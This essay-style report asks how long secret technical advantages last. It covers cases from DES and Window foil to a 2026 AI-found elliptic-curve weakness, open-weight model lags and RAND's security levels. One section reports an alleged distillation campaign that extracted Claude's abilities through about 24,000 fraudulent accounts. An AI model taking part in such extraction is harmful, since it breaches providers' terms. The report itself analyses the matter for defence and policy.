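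Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its Strength Against Attacks* (1994). His team knew about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The cipher was public, but after talks with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the tables secret. Anyone who read those reasons could have worked out the attack, which would have reduced the American lead over other countries in cryptography.

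That secret lasted sixteen years. During that time the NSA presumably read foreign ciphers whose designers, like FEAL's, did not know what to guard against, though nobody outside the agency can say how many. The tables in DES protected its users from the attack, but users had to take them on trust, and many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. The lead was also narrow. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a second general attack, linear cryptanalysis, and a year later he used it to recover a DES key. The tables give no special protection against it. Either the designers had missed this attack, or the NSA knew of it and did not tell IBM.

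Unexplained numbers aroused the same suspicion again in 2000, when the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind much of today's encryption. The NSA had supplied the starting values for the curves without saying where they came from. One story was that an employee had derived them from a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise, but the man who wrote the code had forgotten the details. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the values were timestamps and describes how the AI company's model Claude solved the puzzle. Their origin had stayed hidden for 26 years, although it contained nothing that needed protection.

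GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, a greater advance than differential cryptanalysis, but got less from it. Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, independently reached a version of the idea in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not make its own work public until December 1997.

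Outsiders caught up with GCHQ's idea of public-key cryptography in about six years and with its method in under four. A head start runs from when the leader puts an ability to use until others catch up, and GCHQ had almost none because it hardly used the discovery. Computers were still slow, and armed forces already had couriers to deliver keys. GCHQ also didn't serve the people who find public-key cryptography most useful, strangers who want to do business over an open network.

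### Foil strips that both sides were afraid to drop

A strip of metal foil half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects the radar's signal, so a cloud of strips can hide a fleet of bombers or look like one. By the spring of 1942 British researchers, among them Joan Curran, had strips code-named Window ready for use against the German Würzburg radar, whose wavelength was a little over 50 centimetres. British commanders held them back for about fifteen months, largely because they feared the Germans would pick up the strips, copy them and blind the radar that protected Britain.

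The Germans had already tested similar strips, which they called Düppel, in 1942, and Hermann Göring restricted the work so tightly that his engineers could do little to protect their own radar. Japanese aircraft were dropping something similar over the Solomon Islands by mid-1943. In Europe, each side was guarding a secret the other already knew. The German precautions were close to the worst case in Anderson's model of flaw-finding because they slowed the defender's own testers without slowing the attackers at all.

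Bomber Command first dropped Window, strips of foil that jammed German radar, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent on earlier raids against the city. By morning the foil lay all over the ground, so the first use also ended whatever secrecy was left. German fighters soon changed their tactics, and in the autumn they began to receive a radar with a much longer wavelength that the existing strips did not jam. On the night of 30 March 1944 Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft on a raid against Nuremberg, although moonlight and a long straight route also contributed.

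German bombers began dropping their own strips over England in the autumn of 1943, with much less effect. Germany had few bombers left in the west, and British night fighters were getting radar with a wavelength of about ten centimetres, which coped better with the foil. Britain had therefore used some of the delay to protect itself against the method it was keeping secret. This was probably the greatest benefit of holding the strips back, but it came with fifteen months of bomber losses that Window might have reduced. Both sides ended up with the same foil, but it helped the side doing most of the bombing far more.

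### A Soviet theory in American aircraft

The theory behind stealth aircraft was public, but everything built on it was secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book with a method for calculating how an object's edges scatter radio waves. Older calculations dealt mainly with surfaces. Designers can tilt an aircraft's surfaces to reflect radar away from its source, but much of the signal that still returns comes from the edges. They therefore have to include the edges to predict how visible the aircraft will be to radar. The Soviet authorities saw no reason to stop publication, and the US Air Force had the book translated in 1971.

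Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret development division, describes what followed in his 1994 memoir *Skunk Works*. In 1975 Denys Overholser, one of his specialists, read the translation and saw how to write a program to calculate the radar reflection of a whole aircraft, as long as it consisted of flat panels. Computers of the time could not handle curved ones, which is why the first stealth aircraft had flat, angled surfaces. Lockheed's demonstrator first flew in December 1977 and the F-117 attack aircraft in 1981. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988.

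The Soviet Union had the theory thirteen years before Lockheed used it, and the man who wrote it lived in Moscow. Yet the first Russian stealth fighter flew in January 2010, 32 years after the American demonstrator. American secrecy about shapes and coatings may explain some of this lag, but computers, precision manufacturing, money and the collapse of the Soviet state probably explain more. This case is the strongest historical evidence against step 2 of the argument, that rivals can turn public methods into comparable abilities. It is weaker evidence against step 3, because a rival can sometimes counter an ability without matching it. In March 1999, for example, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 with a Soviet missile system that had entered service in the early 1960s.

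### The half-life of a secret software flaw

These cases are too few and too different to give a rate of rediscovery. Software flaws are numerous enough to estimate a rate for them, and two teams tried to do so in 2017.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied 207 exploits that a private research group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. Exploits are programs that take advantage of a flaw, and these used flaws that the software's maker had not known about. By comparing the collection with public records, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stock in a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

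In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris gave a higher estimate, that a second person finds 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Android phone system, the Chrome and Firefox browsers and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted how often different people reported the same one.

If a secret has the same chance *p* of rediscovery every year, it survives *n* years with probability (1 − p)^n. Its half-life, the time after which half of such secrets have gone, is then

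ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) years

| Rediscovered each year | Half-life | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 11.8 years | 75% | 56% |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 44% | 20% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% | 11% |

The last column also applies to an agency that holds ten independent secrets for one year. If each secret has a 5.7 per cent chance of being lost that year, the agency has a 56 per cent chance of keeping all ten. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of keeping all ten falls to 11 per cent.

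The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. The RAND collection came from professionals who wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that people had reported, often for a reward, to the makers of some of the software most heavily searched for flaws. Many of those were probably easier to find. Both methods also undercount rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could not detect a rediscovery if the second finder also kept it secret. In the data Herr and his colleagues used, the maker usually fixed a flaw soon after the first report, which left little time for anyone to find it again.

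RAND's figures do not fit a single constant rate. At 5.7 per cent a year, the average life would be about 17 years, but the researchers measured 6.9 years. If a quarter of the exploits were gone after a year and a half, the loss in that period was about 17 per cent a year, which is within the range of the other study. Part of the difference may come from exploits that ended in other ways, such as when programmers happened to rewrite the faulty code. An owner should therefore expect a secret to stay useful for less than the twelve-year half-life.

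The rediscovery rate also depends on how hard people are looking. If three times as many equally good searchers look for the same flaws, the chance that a flaw goes a year without being rediscovered falls from 0.943 to 0.943 cubed, or 0.84. Yearly rediscovery rises from 5.7 to 16 per cent, and the half-life falls from about twelve years to four. Cheap automated searching could have the same effect as hiring the extra searchers, and AI systems were finding software flaws in large numbers by 2026.

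The NSA uses the phrase "nobody but us" for secrets it thinks it can safely keep. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, explained in 2013 that if exploiting a weakness takes vast computing power that only the NSA has, the agency may feel no duty to get it fixed. This reasoning is sound as long as the NSA correctly estimates what everyone else can do, but the estimate has to stay correct for years and cover rivals who also hide their abilities. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide which flaws to keep secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this process leans towards secrecy.

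A secret can also be lost without being rediscovered. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for more than five years, and nobody is known to have found the flaw independently in that time. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many owners had not installed it.

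### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have faced the NSA's old choice. In July, Anthropic's researchers used a Claude model to improve the known attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic described both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

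By contrast, it withheld key details of its next result. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but the companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, but did not publish the algorithms' names, the methods or the exact dates of discovery.

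By then outsiders had made a good guess at the target. On 2 December the NSA had told operators of classified systems to move quickly to the post-quantum standards, and had listed the algorithms to look for in their equipment. Within hours, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the traffic on the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already asked for larger curves. Later reporting favours Valsorda's inference. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

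The tables in DES were also a public clue to a secret attack, and sixteen years passed before anyone outside worked out the attack. Such a clue is probably more useful now, because someone who suspects that 256-bit curves have a flaw can set a model to work on that problem for the price of the computing time.

It is unclear how bad the flaw is. Neither the companies nor the government have said whether it breaks the affected standards or only weakens the assumptions behind them, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, heard from a source he trusts that P-256, the most common of NIST's curves, was broken, but he added that cryptographers use that word for anything weaker than expected. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve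 takes about 2^128 steps. If a new attack took 2^100 steps, about 270 million times fewer, a cryptographer would call the curve broken, yet a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out. The companies told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

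Tangermann reports that the Times's sources said Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. If the gap was two months, such a quick rediscovery would be surprising at the older rates. A secret with a 5.7 per cent chance of rediscovery in a year has only about a 1 per cent chance in two months, and at 20 per cent a year the chance is still under 4 per cent. So either those rates are far too low for AI systems, or the two discoveries were not independent, in which case they can't be used to estimate a rate of rediscovery.

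Both are probably true. The companies train similar models on much the same mathematical literature, and they were testing the models' cryptographic abilities at around the same time. Elliptic curves are an obvious target. It also matters whether OpenAI's researchers knew there was an attack to find, because a team that knows one exists can keep going after failures that would make another team give up. "Replicated" suggests that they may have known, while "separately found" suggests that they did not. Nobody outside can check because the companies are withholding the dates.

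The coincidence shows that the discovery did not depend on one exceptional person or one company's secret method, so another developer with comparable models could probably make it too. We can infer little from it about developers with weaker models, and it is no evidence that anyone in China or elsewhere has already made the discovery.

It also suggests that a rival's chance of finding the weakness isn't the same every year. The chance may stay close to zero until the rival's models are good enough, and then rise quickly. The secret would then last about as long as the rival takes to catch up. OpenAI told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, and Schneier, reasoning this way, expects that to help only "for a few months, until the open-source models catch up". The blogger Andy Wang gives a Chinese model between a few months and a year to catch up (*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic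 attack NSA had known since 2015?*, 2026).

Even a few months' lead may still help, because a defender can use the time to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. If rivals are six months behind, a company that switches in five months is safe from new attacks, but a bank that needs three years is exposed for two and a half years. Switching does not protect messages that adversaries have stored, and the NSA warned that they are already storing encrypted data to read later.

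The US government has tried to make the secret last longer. It asked the companies to pause this research, VandeHei reports, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the NSA was also weighing sweeping restrictions on such research. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), citing Reuters, says that the rules could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Its headline quotes the usual objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

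A pause reduces what a thief could take from the American companies. But it does not slow a foreign laboratory doing its own research, and it stops the companies from finding the next weakness before someone else does. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly noted that American laboratories are not the only ones and that early discovery gives defenders time to act. The two companies also have a commercial interest in avoiding a pause, though their argument does not depend on it. A pause makes the most sense if theft is a rival's quickest way to get the attack, and the least if rivals are a few months from finding it themselves.

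### Secrets that nobody has exposed

Wang suspects that the NSA had known about the weakness since at least 2015, when it published a new list of approved algorithms. The list dropped the 256-bit curve that the previous one had allowed, but brought back RSA, an older method, at a strength that experts consider roughly equal to that curve's. That year the agency also advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Wang also argues that if the agency had first learned of the attack a few weeks ago, it could hardly be confident that larger curves are still safe.

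There are more innocent explanations. The older list already required the larger curve for top-secret material, so an agency that wanted one list for every level of secrecy would have kept that curve. The NSA also said in 2015 that it was worried about quantum computers. Its lenient treatment of RSA needs a different explanation, which may be that older systems were staying in use longer than the agency had planned, as it said at the time. Wang's theory is possible but unproven. If it is right, the secret lasted at least eleven years, and for much of that time the agency could have read traffic that people thought was safe.

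Cases like this distort any estimate of how long secrets last. Soghoian notes that no American codebreaking success since the Second World War has been documented in detail, so outsiders don't know what the NSA's mathematicians have achieved. IBM and GCHQ both disclosed their discoveries only after others had published the same ones. Suppose that agencies hold 100 secret methods and outsiders rediscover 30. If the agencies later admit to 20 of those 30 but only two of the other 70, a historian will count 22 cases and find that 20 of them, or 91 per cent, ended in rediscovery, although the true share is 30 per cent.

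The record can also err in the other direction, by overstating how long a method stayed secret. A rival intelligence service that rediscovers a method has good reason to stay silent, so the first finder goes on believing the secret is safe, as the British and the Germans did with their foil. Soviet codebreakers may have known differential cryptanalysis well before 1990. Nobody can say which of the two errors is larger.

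At least one secret that lasted for decades has come out. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold rigged machines to more than a hundred countries, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. Newspapers reported suspicions in the 1990s, after Iran had arrested one of the firm's salesmen, but many governments kept buying. The agencies were mostly hiding who owned one company and what changes the owners had ordered. A foreign mathematician could not have worked out who owned Crypto AG, but anyone with a good enough AI model can look for a weakness in an elliptic curve.

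## Measurements of how fast AI methods and abilities spread

How long a secret stays useful may depend mostly on how far behind the rivals' AI models are. Outsiders cannot inspect a rival's secret models, but they can test open-weight ones. These set a floor on rivals' abilities, because any state, company or criminal gang with enough computers can use them from the day they are released. Researchers therefore ask how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

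### How researchers measure the lag

When an open-weight model's weights come out, the simplest way to measure its lag behind closed models is to find the first publicly available closed model that scored as high on the same benchmark, and count the days since that model came out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and it scored about as high as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

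The lag on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag. If a new open-weight model came out every 60 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 64 days at one release to 124 days just before the next, averaging 94 days.

Both figures measure past lags. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368. If the gaps that have not yet closed prove long, the past lags will have understated the leader's advantage.

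Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one index and averages the lag over every day in a period. In October 2025 it put the average at three months, or about 7 points on the index. For January to May 2026 it found an average of four months, or 8 points.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the data. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. In April 2026, for example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, which was above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi K2.6's plausible range, 148 to 159, overlapped heavily with Gemini 3 Pro's, so the lenient test may treat the two as level. When Epoch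 AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

### Why the estimates range from three months to ten

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they compare different models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies such as Meta made many of the best early open-weight models, which shortened the lag for open-weight models but not for Chinese ones. By December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi had overtaken the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo. Kimi was about three months behind the frontier, and Ergo was about six months behind.

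The choice of test matters as much. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions or closely similar ones, and makers of open-weight models probably do this more. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

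Lags were longer in some tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That ability is closer to reading satellite images than most of what the general indexes cover. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking in October 2026.

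Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives one of the shorter estimates, with the best open-weight models 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models, used data from METR, an independent evaluator, on how long a task AI models can complete. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

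| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a strict test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
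| Raschka | Best open-weight model and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

These figures exclude unreleased models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. A government that can use a company's internal models may therefore have a lead several months longer than the public lag, though a rival may also be hiding better models. That possible lead matters for the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing unreleased models.

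Scores also miss part of what makes a model useful. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, crediting both the model and Anthropic's software around it. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number can also hide which abilities a model has and lacks. A defender would do better to measure the lag in the ability it is worried about.

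It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each era, open-weight models caught up with the first leading model in about half the time it had taken in the previous era. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era of models that work as agents, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. But the trend rests on only three eras and depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 was the stronger of the first two agentic models on the same benchmarks, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. By contrast, the gap on the 17 benchmarks was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

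### How methods and abilities travel

The length of a lag doesn't show how followers caught up, and a defender's options depend on how they did. A published paper makes a method available to everyone at once, including the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that large American companies still follow academic research. They can use what DeepSeek publishes as freely as DeepSeek can use their work. Open publication therefore speeds up both sides, and it narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it.

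A rival that downloads released weights gets a finished ability, though it still needs computers to run the model and usually cannot rebuild it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the formal definition of open source requires. The supply of open weights depends on company policy, which changes often. Meta argued for open weights in 2024 but later prepared to keep its next models closed, while Baidu abandoned closed models after DeepSeek's success.

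Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers. They move both to and from the leading labs, but higher pay favours the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is about half as much even after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But a rival may need to hire only one person to learn a particular technique, so gaining more researchers than they lose gives the leaders limited protection.

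Developers can reinvent a method without any contact with its inventors. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners attempted with more confidence once one had managed it. A company that releases a product with a new ability encourages rivals in the same way, even if it publishes nothing about how the product works.

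A thief can steal a finished model or, as Aschenbrenner feared, the methods behind every later one, but stolen methods help only a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to use them. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' conversations. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models, so guarding those systems better would not have protected what employees wrote on the forum.

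### DeepSeek-R1 after OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It did not publish the detailed method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly so that competitors could not train on it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method.

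DeepSeek already had one of the main ingredients. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, its researchers had published a training method called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

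advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer receives an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct answer and less likely to reason as it did in the others. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method needs problems of suitable difficulty whose answers a program can check, but it doesn't need examples of OpenAI's hidden reasoning.

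How quickly DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI depends on the test. By Raschka's measure, R1 matched o1-preview when it was released, 130 days after o1-preview. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was 12.1 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an update in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. On either measure, withholding the method gave OpenAI a lead of less than a year.

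It is harder to say which channel mattered most. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In the version of its paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training the base model on outputs from OpenAI's models, but said that the web pages in its training data included many answers those models had written. Training on these answers could transfer some ability even if DeepSeek didn't intend to copy. It doesn't explain the new training method, which DeepSeek had begun to publish before o1 was released. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek combined public methods and its own research with the knowledge that the approach could work, and perhaps also gained something from OpenAI's outputs.

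R1 also cost more than its reputation suggests. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Another laboratory using the published method can skip some of those experiments but still has to buy computers.

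### Learning from a rival's answers

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It alleged that the accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with the model, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

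Part of the dispute is over which uses of distillation are legitimate. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation in a longer argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. DeepSeek's statement in *Nature* was about the training of R1 and does not address the accusation about Claude. How much the copying helped the copier matters more to a defender than whether it was lawful.

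The alleged 16 million exchanges could provide enough data to distil a model. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to Epoch AI. The exchanges would supply that many if they averaged only 250 tokens each. If three companies split them equally, each company would need an average of 750 tokens per exchange. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

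DeepSeek's own experiments give an idea of what distillation transfers. Its engineers trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, then tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Size in use (parameters) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
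| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. Even the smallest copy kept most of R1's skill at competition problems, but it lost more than half of the science score, where a model needs to know more facts. A copy can therefore look equal to the original on a well-chosen benchmark and be much weaker elsewhere.

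Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation lets a company reach a given level of general ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The company probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning for reasoning and agent work. A leading company that keeps its best models to itself to prevent copying gives up the revenue from them.

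### Is the algorithm the scarce part?

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If an algorithm makes everyone's computers three times as productive, a laboratory with ten times the computers still has ten times the capacity. Shared algorithms narrow such a gap only when they help the poorer side more, and Epoch AI sees little sign that published or copied methods do so. Even a company that learned a competitor's secret on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not removed their need to do research.

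A rough calculation shows how much of the lag a shortage of computers could explain. On top of the roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, the computing power used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Together these multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by about 15 a year. If a rival has the same algorithms but *g* times less computing power, it reaches the leader's present level after

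log(g) / log(15) years

For a tenfold gap, that is about ten months. If distillation cuts the computing power the rival needs by a factor of three, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, and the time falls to a little over five months. Most of the measured lags lie near this range, so differences in computing power could explain them even if both sides used the same algorithms. Other combinations could also explain them, such as a smaller gap in computing power and a few months of secret algorithmic progress.

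Some algorithms give a larger advantage to those with more computing power, even when everyone can read them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) re-examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much efficiency fell, but these experiments explained less than a factor of ten. Other published improvements added less than another factor of ten. They then trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. When they counted that advantage at the largest scale, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of which came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

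Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so any laboratory could use it, but small laboratories gained far less from it than large ones. This difference weakens Aschenbrenner's formula for valuing secrets, which treats a year of algorithmic progress as the same multiple for everyone. A stolen method may be worth much less to a thief with few computers than to the laboratory that invented it.

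*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same amount of electricity. The generating capacity that Dotterrer counted in China's favour is therefore of limited use until China has more chips. Comparing two sites does not show each country's total computing power, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad or buy smuggled chips.

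Computing power mainly limits who can reach the frontier first, and does much less to stop a rival from using slightly older abilities. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A chip shortage will hardly hinder an attacker that needs only the abilities of last year's best model. Navy B's ship detector needs little computing power compared with a language model, and labelled images are still its scarce ingredient.

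### What it would take to keep algorithms secret

In July 2026, RAND published the most detailed account of what protecting algorithms would involve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop for security and AI specialists and listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. Most also threaten model weights, but six are specific to insights. These six include watching somebody's screen, drawing an employee into conversation, and learning from former employees. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories.

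An insight's value is a poor guide to how hard it is to steal. Workshop participants said that someone could explain the transformer's central mechanism in casual conversation at a party. By contrast, a valuable training system might take tens of thousands of lines of code, which no visitor could memorise. Some insights are also visible in the product. OpenAI could hide how it made o1, but not that spending longer on reasoning improved a model's answers.

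The framework matches five security levels to five classes of attacker. Each level keeps the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key computers |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, sharing only with teams that need to know |
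| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules, encryption between compartments |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | Security clearances, no remote work, nobody working across the most secret compartments |

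RAND makes compartmentalisation the central principle. A company divides its research into compartments and gives each employee access only to what their work requires, so that one spy or careless person cannot reveal everything. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the company keeps access lists, and at level 4 the operating system prevents even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. Level 5 may also require living quarters on site. RAND says only that a level 5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

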